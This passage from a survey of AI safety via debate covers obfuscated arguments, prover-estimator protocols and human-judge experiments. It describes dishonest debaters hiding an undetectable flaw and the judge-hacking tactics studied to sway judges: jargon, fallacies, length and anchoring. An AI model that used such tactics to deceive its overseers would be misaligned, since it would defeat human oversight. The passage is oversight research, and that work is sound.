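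Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw cannot be found. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defends each of those two statements in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this hides the error so well. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, "A implies F" is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody can tell which without settling A. The debater can then split each claim again using another unsettled statement. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still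 only one is false.

### A hundred steps and time to check ten

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one of them is false. The judge has time to check ten. If the honest debater knows which step is false, the judge needs to check only that one. Otherwise, the judge might as well check ten steps at random, with a one in ten chance of finding the error.

The other nine times, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as they would if the whole argument were sound. If the judge initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound, finding ten correct steps raises that chance to only about 53% (1 ÷ 1.9). To reach 95%, the judge would have to check 95 steps.

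Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either. In the debate about counting primes, Bob won in about seven rounds because he could work out which half contained the lie. Here he can't tell, so he has to guess at each split, and a debate that narrows the argument to one step reaches the false step about 1% of the time.

The judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can be long too. Some of the honest trees the team drew for comparison had about 30 nodes with less than half the tree filled in. The two sides in those trees also disagreed little about individual claims. The largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

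A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This works if the honest debater can explain why they would have noticed an error in their own sound-looking argument but not in the opponent's. The team replied that this explanation may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may have learned from many problems that one approach tends to get messy, but be unable to justify this to a layperson.

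The evidence for the problem comes mostly from the team's own attempts to find the flaws. The team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have done better. But a trained model may be better than people at constructing such arguments.

### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but a person can still split a question into parts that the model cannot answer. For example, a fast test can show that the product of two large primes isn't prime without finding either factor, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors when the number is large enough.

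Suppose a person wants to know whether a number is prime. They divide the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges and ask a model whether each range contains a factor. The model finds none and answers no every time. It is right about 99 ranges, but the person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

This split is obviously poor, since a fast test exists. On an unfamiliar subject, a person may not be able to tell a poor split from a good one. In a reply to a reader, the team said that the two kinds of tree can look the same until someone unpacks them completely, which is the work amplification was meant to avoid.

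Barnes and Christiano had hoped that both schemes could verify anything for which a step-by-step argument exists, even if the argument was far too large for anyone to read. They now thought people could trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to expose an error. The argument has to be either small enough to search or robust enough that it would take many errors to produce a false conclusion.

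They also doubted that experts could always supply such an argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of concepts and intuitions built up over years. It may be impractical to write out the reasons in steps a layperson can check and still justify that confidence.

### Whether theory had foreseen it

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it counts only the judge's work and the length of the debate and leaves out the computation needed to find an error. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that identifying a flawed subproblem may take much more computation than creating one.

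Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have realistic limits, people can trust only conclusions in a much smaller complexity class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can make random choices. In practice, people can trust a conclusion only if the debaters can write out the whole argument for it.

Complexity theorists already knew that the provers' computational power matters. Early work on competing provers, from 1981 onwards, gave them unlimited power. By 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had studied a more practical setting, where a client hands a computation to competing servers it doesn't trust. If two servers run the same program and get different results, they can compare their records and find the first step where they differ. The honest server can find the error because it has done the whole calculation itself. In the physics debates, the honest debater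 had solved the problem in a different way and had no matching record to compare.

Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. They link to a document about the problem, but a reader reported being unable to open it.

Obfuscated arguments were therefore partly foreseen. The assumption that failed was already in print, but the published lists of worries do not describe a debater who deliberately splits an easy question into parts that nobody can answer. Someone could have worked out the prime factor example in 2018, since it uses only mathematics from the 1970s, but only the debates showed that the same tactic worked in ordinary language, on questions about icebergs and trains.

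### Writing out the whole argument

One way to address the problem is to make the debaters write out every step. A reader of the 2020 report suggested this, and the team agreed that it works when the argument is short enough. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proved results for a similar approach, in which both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

In the 100-step case, Alice writes out all the steps, Bob checks each one and points to the false one, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can do this because he has time for 100 checks even though the judge does not.

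The method becomes impractical when the argument is too long for the debaters as well as for the judge. If each claim splits into ten others and this happens ten times, the debaters have to work through ten billion claims at the bottom level, even though the judge needs to check only one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to asking a programmer for documentation so complete that it answers every plausible criticism in advance.

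Later work confirmed that the judge's time is not the main obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose a circuit of simple logical operations, or gates, computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, this is about 23 bits, 20 for the number and three for the output and inputs.

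The same paper proves that the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge can't do much better than this, even by choosing at random which bits to read.

But Bob still has to know which gate to name. In the 100-step argument, he needs only seven bits to name the false step, but he has to find it first. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of limited debaters as an open problem.

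### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of her claims is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small initial reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob agrees with her.
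2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. He might say, for example, that exactly one is false.
4. The system randomly draws a set of true and false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the claim above. If the result is higher than Bob's earlier probability and Alice had said that it was too low, she gains the difference. If she had said that it was too high, she loses the difference.
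5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains in these comparisons. To make money from him, she has to know where his estimates are wrong and in which direction.

In the 100-step argument, Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be true, with exactly one false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. Suppose she then picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and has a person check it. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is false, so on average she gains nothing. In an ordinary recursive debate, where Bob has to guess which step is false, she would win 99 times out of 100.

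But Bob can give the same estimates when all 100 steps are true. An honest Alice then gains 0.01 per debate, while a dishonest Alice averages zero. The judge would need hundreds of debates to tell the two apart reliably, and by then could have checked every step.

### What the protocol guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The split into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. If one of 100 necessary steps is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one, ε is 1% but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 100.

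An argument that combines many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. The conclusion would be overturned only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is about 4.

One of the protocol's two guarantees is completeness, which means that an honest prover can do well. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, then over d levels of splitting she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Bob may lie for several rounds, but eventually he or the human judge has to give a true answer. Alice then wins more than she has lost so far, because the stakes rise each round.

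Soundness means that Alice gains nothing on average by lying. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob can keep her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited amount. This guarantee holds even if her arguments are unstable, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims instead of accepting false ones.

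Several conditions limit what this means in practice:

- The guarantee of soundness is an average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict on each one.
- Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The theory assumes that she commits to a strategy first and that he then finds the best response.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers.
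- The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split. A long argument would have to unfold over several levels, with only a few subclaims at each.

The original proof also contained an error. The first version defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead, and its main theorem relies on this corrected definition.

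### How many checks an argument needs

Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how easily errors in those answers could overturn her conclusion. If the conclusion is too sensitive to such errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person checks the last one.

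Bob never has to know where the error is. If Alice's original answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of moving to another wrong answer, so a debate of d rounds catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 others and ρ is 4, three rounds lead to about 970,000 possible final claims, but a single debate still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose her.

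The following table applies the idea to arguments about the size of the 100-step case. In the last two rows, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and Bob checks ten of the papers she says support it.

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that make the conclusion false | Chance that ten random checks find an error |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps are true | 1 of 100 | 10% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 1 of 50 | 20% |
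| 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 17 of 66 | 96% |

This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree, the number of checks has to grow in proportion to ρ^d. For the 100-step argument, a method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 90 checks. With ten checks, no method can guarantee being right more than 55% of the time.

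The result leaves two possible ways forward. Debaters may know something about the argument's structure that lets them find errors faster than they could by asking questions, as the honest debater does when the argument follows their own reasoning. Or a protocol might use some known property of human judgement. Mathematicians have used properties of computer programs this way by inspecting their code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person.

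### The exchange over what the theory settles

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in June 2025 and said it did not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They also argued that a true claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it, though they used a definition of stability that was later corrected.

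Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title "a bit misleading". Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked why the result was not a significant advance, since it showed that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation that way, because a judge can avoid false conclusions by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty in 2020 was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and she did not think the protocol solved the original examples.

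Irving agreed with her main assessment. He thought the next step was to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation. In his view, most experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect the problem.

Barnes saw hope in the possibility that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or that a protocol could detect when the debaters would have found an error if there had been one. She thought it plausible that her 2020 recipe does not work for every claim. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought it easy to find exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. Such a model may be able to identify a correct translation without having a compact argument for it.

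Other readers questioned the protocol's assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory applies to debaters with similar abilities and knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. Another reader asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as believing anything that sounds positive. Irving said this could make the underlying argument unsafe even if the debate worked as intended.

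Barnes's position is the better supported of the two. Under prover-estimator debate, an obfuscated argument no longer wins when nobody can find its error. But the team's honest physics arguments from 2020 were also long and depended on many claims at once, so the protocol may reject those too. The later result by Li and colleagues also supports her, since it shows that better rules alone can't rescue such arguments while human judgement remains a black box.

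### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

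Guan and Hou ran up to 100 training iterations. In each one, they trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. Every fifth iteration, they also used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for making splits that led to correct answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a later run with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level. A run with an eight-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 iterations and didn't clearly improve either.

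Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory do not necessarily produce strategies models can learn. They say the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But the prover barely changed during training, so there is little sign that it learned to exploit anything. A model that can't split a question coherently or judge a subclaim about a passage can't play the game well, whatever the incentives.

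The experiment also didn't measure obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou planned to compare the method with direct answers and ordinary debate, but they report no accuracy figures for either comparison. Their account of earlier work also has mistakes, such as the claim that the 2018 theorem covers debaters limited to polynomial time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the protocol, though it does show that small models may fail before obfuscation becomes relevant.

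For a better test, Guan and Hou suggest first making the judge's verdicts consistent and training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, and only then introducing deep arguments with hidden flaws. Barnes recommended well-trained human judges and a demanding accuracy target, like the one her team had set for the physics debates.

Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible only to the debaters. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so checking its steps would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

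## What human judges do with a debate

In most experiments with human judges, debates went wrong for simpler reasons than obfuscated arguments, which would defeat even a careful judge. For example, judges skimmed the arguments, or honest debaters left out the best quotation. Experiments since 2022 have partly answered the questions about judges that Irving and Askell left open in 2019.

### Arguments that added nothing

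The first large test used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long stories that Guan and Hou later used for training. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers, in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers answered the questions, with 90 seconds to look through a story of about 5,000 words. Each worker saw only the story for some questions, the story and the quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest.

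Judges did better with the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't help them further. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, which were about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

Many judges may hardly have read the arguments. They typically took 54 seconds with quotations alone and 57 seconds with quotations and two arguments, although two full-length arguments would take about 40 seconds to read. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them because they were too misleading. Judges who ignored the arguments did about as well as those who read them.

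The writers had also worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran a fuller test, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They kept only the better-performing half of 32 trial judges, gave those judges up to five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain.

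Judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time with both rounds of argument, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% with only the story and quotations. The difference could be due to chance. When the team changed the scoring to favor abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, errors fell to 13–14% with or without arguments.

The 2018 and 2019 papers predicted that judges would lose track of a debate or believe a lie, but did not describe judges who distrust both sides and go back to the text. This difficulty counts as partly foreseen because the general worry about judges had been published.

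### Live debates about a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY, but its judges never read the story. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and had to say how likely each answer was. The judge also decided when to stop, and every extra round took 0.05 points off the judge's score.

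For comparison, some judges took part in a consultancy, where a single adviser had as much space as two debaters. The team also ran both debate and consultancy with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but the judges were still people.

| Judge accuracy | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 as expert | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

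With human experts, debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and judges reached their verdicts after seeing 3.5% of the story. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so the team estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

The ten-point advantage is only just significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.04), and the test assumes independent sessions, although the same 19 people took part many times. The team also added consultancy four months after the debates began, so the two conditions differed in who took part and when, but partial controls supported the result.

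Judges were less good at knowing when they were right. Under the scoring rule, a judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. In human debates the average score was −0.89, and in the other three conditions it was below −1. A judge in the human debates who always reported 84% confidence would have averaged about −0.75, including the penalty for extra rounds. The actual judges scored lower because they were too confident when they were wrong.

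Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each wrong verdict, allowing more than one per debate. The honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a later experiment with model debaters, also traced most wrong verdicts to poor work by the honest side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that model judges miss clear arguments too.

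In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in 8% the judge stopped right after changing sides.

The 2018 debate paper had warned of that last mistake, saying that a verdict means little if each new statement still swings the judge. Irving and Askell only partly foresaw the problem of overlooked evidence. They expected people to be imperfect stand-ins for AI debaters, but they worried that people would lie poorly, not that honest debaters would miss their best point. The team suggested making judges wait for another round after the first one and whenever they change their minds, which would be easy to test.

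### What differed between the failures and the success

| | One round | Two rounds | Live debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Length | One argument per side | An argument and a rebuttal per side | As long as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
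| Comparison | The judge without arguments | The judge without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |

Michael and colleagues attribute their better result to longer debates, the judge's questions and the hidden story. All of these changed at once, along with the debaters and the comparison, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. The change in comparison, shown in the last row, matters a great deal. The earlier studies tested whether arguments add anything to good quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable one. Both results could be right, and which comparison should count as success is a separate dispute.

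The GPT-4 debates kept the judge's questions, the unlimited length and the hidden story, and still did no better than consultancy, which suggests that the debaters' skill matters. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human adviser did. Consultancy gets worse as advisers get better at deceiving, so part of debate's advantage with human experts comes from consultancy doing worse with them.

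The judge's access to the story is a more likely explanation for the difference than feedback or the chance to ask questions. Someone who can search the story may learn more by doing so than by reading two arguments, one of which is misleading. When the story is hidden, the debate is the judge's only source of information. Feedback alone does not explain the difference, because Parrish and colleagues' online workers also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The judge's questions are not essential either, since people in one later experiment gained from reading finished transcripts.

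### Judges who start with an opinion

Michael and colleagues' debates were about obscure science-fiction stories, which hardly anyone has a view about, and 91% of judges began with between 45% and 55% confidence in a given answer. The debates therefore did little to test the 2018 paper's concern about judges who already believe something false.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. From 650 candidates they chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued from scientific sources for three rounds, and judges could question them. The researchers ran 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy.

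| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report the largest benefit for mainstream judges, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

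Consultancy did the most harm when the adviser was wrong and the judge had started with the right answer. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges in that position kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Having an opponent who can answer false claims seems to protect people from being talked out of true beliefs.

The study is a milder test of prejudice than it appears. Sceptics began only two to four points behind mainstream judges, so their general outlook was a poor predictor of whether they would misjudge these particular claims. The 2018 warning, by contrast, was about people who hold a specific false belief and resist correction.

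*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, designed so that a false general belief would lead people to the false claim in each pair. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. About half of the 507 participants began with the false general belief, and each participant judged one case. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three statements of up to 100 words.

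Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), which fits 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The improvement from debate is real, but the group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, and part of the gain may come from people giving up a false belief without finding the true one. With 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

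Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related claims. Some participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as participants asked about the debated claim itself, but again not clearly above chance.

Judges' prior beliefs were an expected difficulty, and both experiments suggest that they weaken debate but do not make it fail. However, neither experiment tested a subject where people's politics or livelihood depended on the answer to each question.

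### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to weaker language models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models knew far more of the answers beforehand than the human judges did, so they had less room to improve and more correct answers that a debate could overturn.

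To imitate prior beliefs, the team wrote a true or false general belief into the models' instructions. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate if it had the true belief (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate if it had the false one (13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with a false belief (3.5% to 20.2%). These figures are hard to compare with those for people, because a model that sticks to its assigned belief may just be following instructions. Rahman and colleagues' model judges, which were told to imitate particular kinds of people, reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

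### Trusting a model that is usually right

Most debate experiments make each answer equally likely to be correct, so a judge gains nothing by trusting the expert. In real use, people often know which answer a model prefers and that the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that this changes the judge's task. A judge who always agrees with the model will usually be right but provides no oversight, because they miss all of the model's mistakes.

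They first reexamined an encouraging 2022 experiment, in which Samuel Bowman and others found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. Bowman's team had suggested that people succeeded by cross-examining the model. But in the transcripts on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none.

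This pattern is consistent with judges answering when they know and deferring to the model when they don't. It is also consistent with people talking longer about questions they find hard. The pattern did not appear on questions about stories, whose answers nobody could know in advance. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case for cross-examination, but it doesn't show that deference explains the result.

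Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes doing research online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone.

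Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what you already believe. One participant explained that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That participant might also have reasoned sensibly after a search in which the mistakes were too hard to find. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards its mistakes.

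The extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, *Confirmation bias*, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to debate. Half of the 192 participants read a model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

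But people who read both arguments moved less towards the model's preferred answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate where that answer was wrong. If the effect is real, even a single exchange of arguments makes judges less deferential, but it also leads them to reject some right answers. Overall accuracy can obscure this effect because the model was right on three questions out of four. The experiment did not test longer debates.

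Research on automation had described people's excessive trust in machines years before anyone tested it in oversight, but the proposals for debate did not address this difficulty. They focused on how debaters might influence a judge, not on bias the judge has before the debate begins.

### How a bias becomes a way to win

A judge's random mistakes lower accuracy but give debaters no tactic to learn. Predictable mistakes are worse because debaters can learn to win by exploiting them, which is called judge hacking. Suppose judges choose the honest side in 60% of debates, and a dishonest debater finds that technical language raises its win rate from 40% to 49%. Training rewards winning, so the dishonest debater learns to use more jargon. The honest debater has the same incentive, and neither becomes more truthful.

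Judges in the earliest data showed a small bias toward longer arguments. In Parrish and colleagues' one-round study, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested such tactics on purpose. They used detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, both on the same evidence. The team then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

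- It returned to facts from the opening, so that first impressions would dominate.
- It included logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options.
- It used technical or legal language that added no information.
- It gave an extra reason and argued at greater length.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimated effects of the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

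Two features of the design probably enlarge the effect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and pushed none of them the other way. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, as debate relies on it to do. The experiment therefore shows that these tactics can sway judges, but not that they would still work against an opponent who can respond. On the other hand, a debater trained on thousands of verdicts might find much stronger tactics.

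Irving and Askell foresaw judge hacking in 2019, when they warned that debaters would play to a judge's bias. They also suspected that debate does harm when a judge's ability falls below some threshold, but none of these experiments has located that threshold.

### Juries

Irving and Askell also asked whether teams judge better than individuals. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and others showed theoretically in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce this danger.

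A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes, as with votes on the individual steps of an argument. Training would teach a debater to look for weaknesses that most jurors share.

Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting by grouping the answers of people who had already judged debates. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The latter figure was the study's best result for human judges.

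Most of that gain of almost 20 points comes from the debate rather than the vote. Individual judges from the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a simple vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four. If three judges were each that accurate and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. The starting figures are low partly because voting makes a group less accurate when most of its members are wrong.

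Weighting votes by confidence is somewhat justified, since judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. But raising the threshold to 85% barely improved accuracy and left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy among people who deliberated with two language models instead rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

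Experiments with panels of models suggest how discussion among judges can go wrong. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five models and gave them different personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Some of the models in the mixed panels may have been better judges, so diversity may not explain all of the improvement. Going from three judges to seven made no clear difference.

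The 2019 paper raised teams as an open question but didn't identify them as a source of error, so it at most partly anticipated that discussion might favour wrong answers.

### Telling good judges from bad

Some people seem to judge better than others. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the two best judges were right in all 36 of their combined cases, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck accounts for some of this. If those two judged 18 debates each, someone of average accuracy would have had about a 4% chance of a perfect record, and any of 19 people might have achieved one.

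In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, workers who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, though the correlations were modest, between 0.15 and 0.43. General tests of reasoning were of little use for predicting accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' 192-person experiment. Skill with numbers correlated with accuracy at only 0.25, and did not predict it once the analysis controlled for other factors.

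Practice raised the online workers' accuracy by about four points whether or not they saw arguments, so they were probably learning the task in general rather than how to judge a debate. In the 192-person experiment, half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for a good way of questioning the model, but this made no measurable difference.

Irving and Askell's questions about training judges and transfer between subjects remain open. None of these studies trained some judges and left others untrained, and in the debate experiments each judge worked with only one kind of material. Michael and colleagues proposed training a model on the verdicts of skilled human judges and using it to judge debates on many subjects. The model would repeat any mistakes those judges share.

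## When a weaker model judges stronger ones

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues, for example, needed 19 people for about 400 sessions. Language models can judge debates much faster, so experimenters can repeat a test with different questions, rules and judges. They can also choose how capable the judge is, which is hard to do with people. But models may react to a debate differently from people. Carro and colleagues found that debates that corrected people misled some weaker models.

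The judge also has to be at a disadvantage, or the debaters would have nothing to contribute. Experimenters create this disadvantage with either an information asymmetry, where the debaters see a text or picture that the judge can't, or a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task. People who supervise very capable AI systems will mainly face a capability gap, but most of the encouraging results come from tests with an information asymmetry, which is easier to arrange.

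### A judge that sees six pixels

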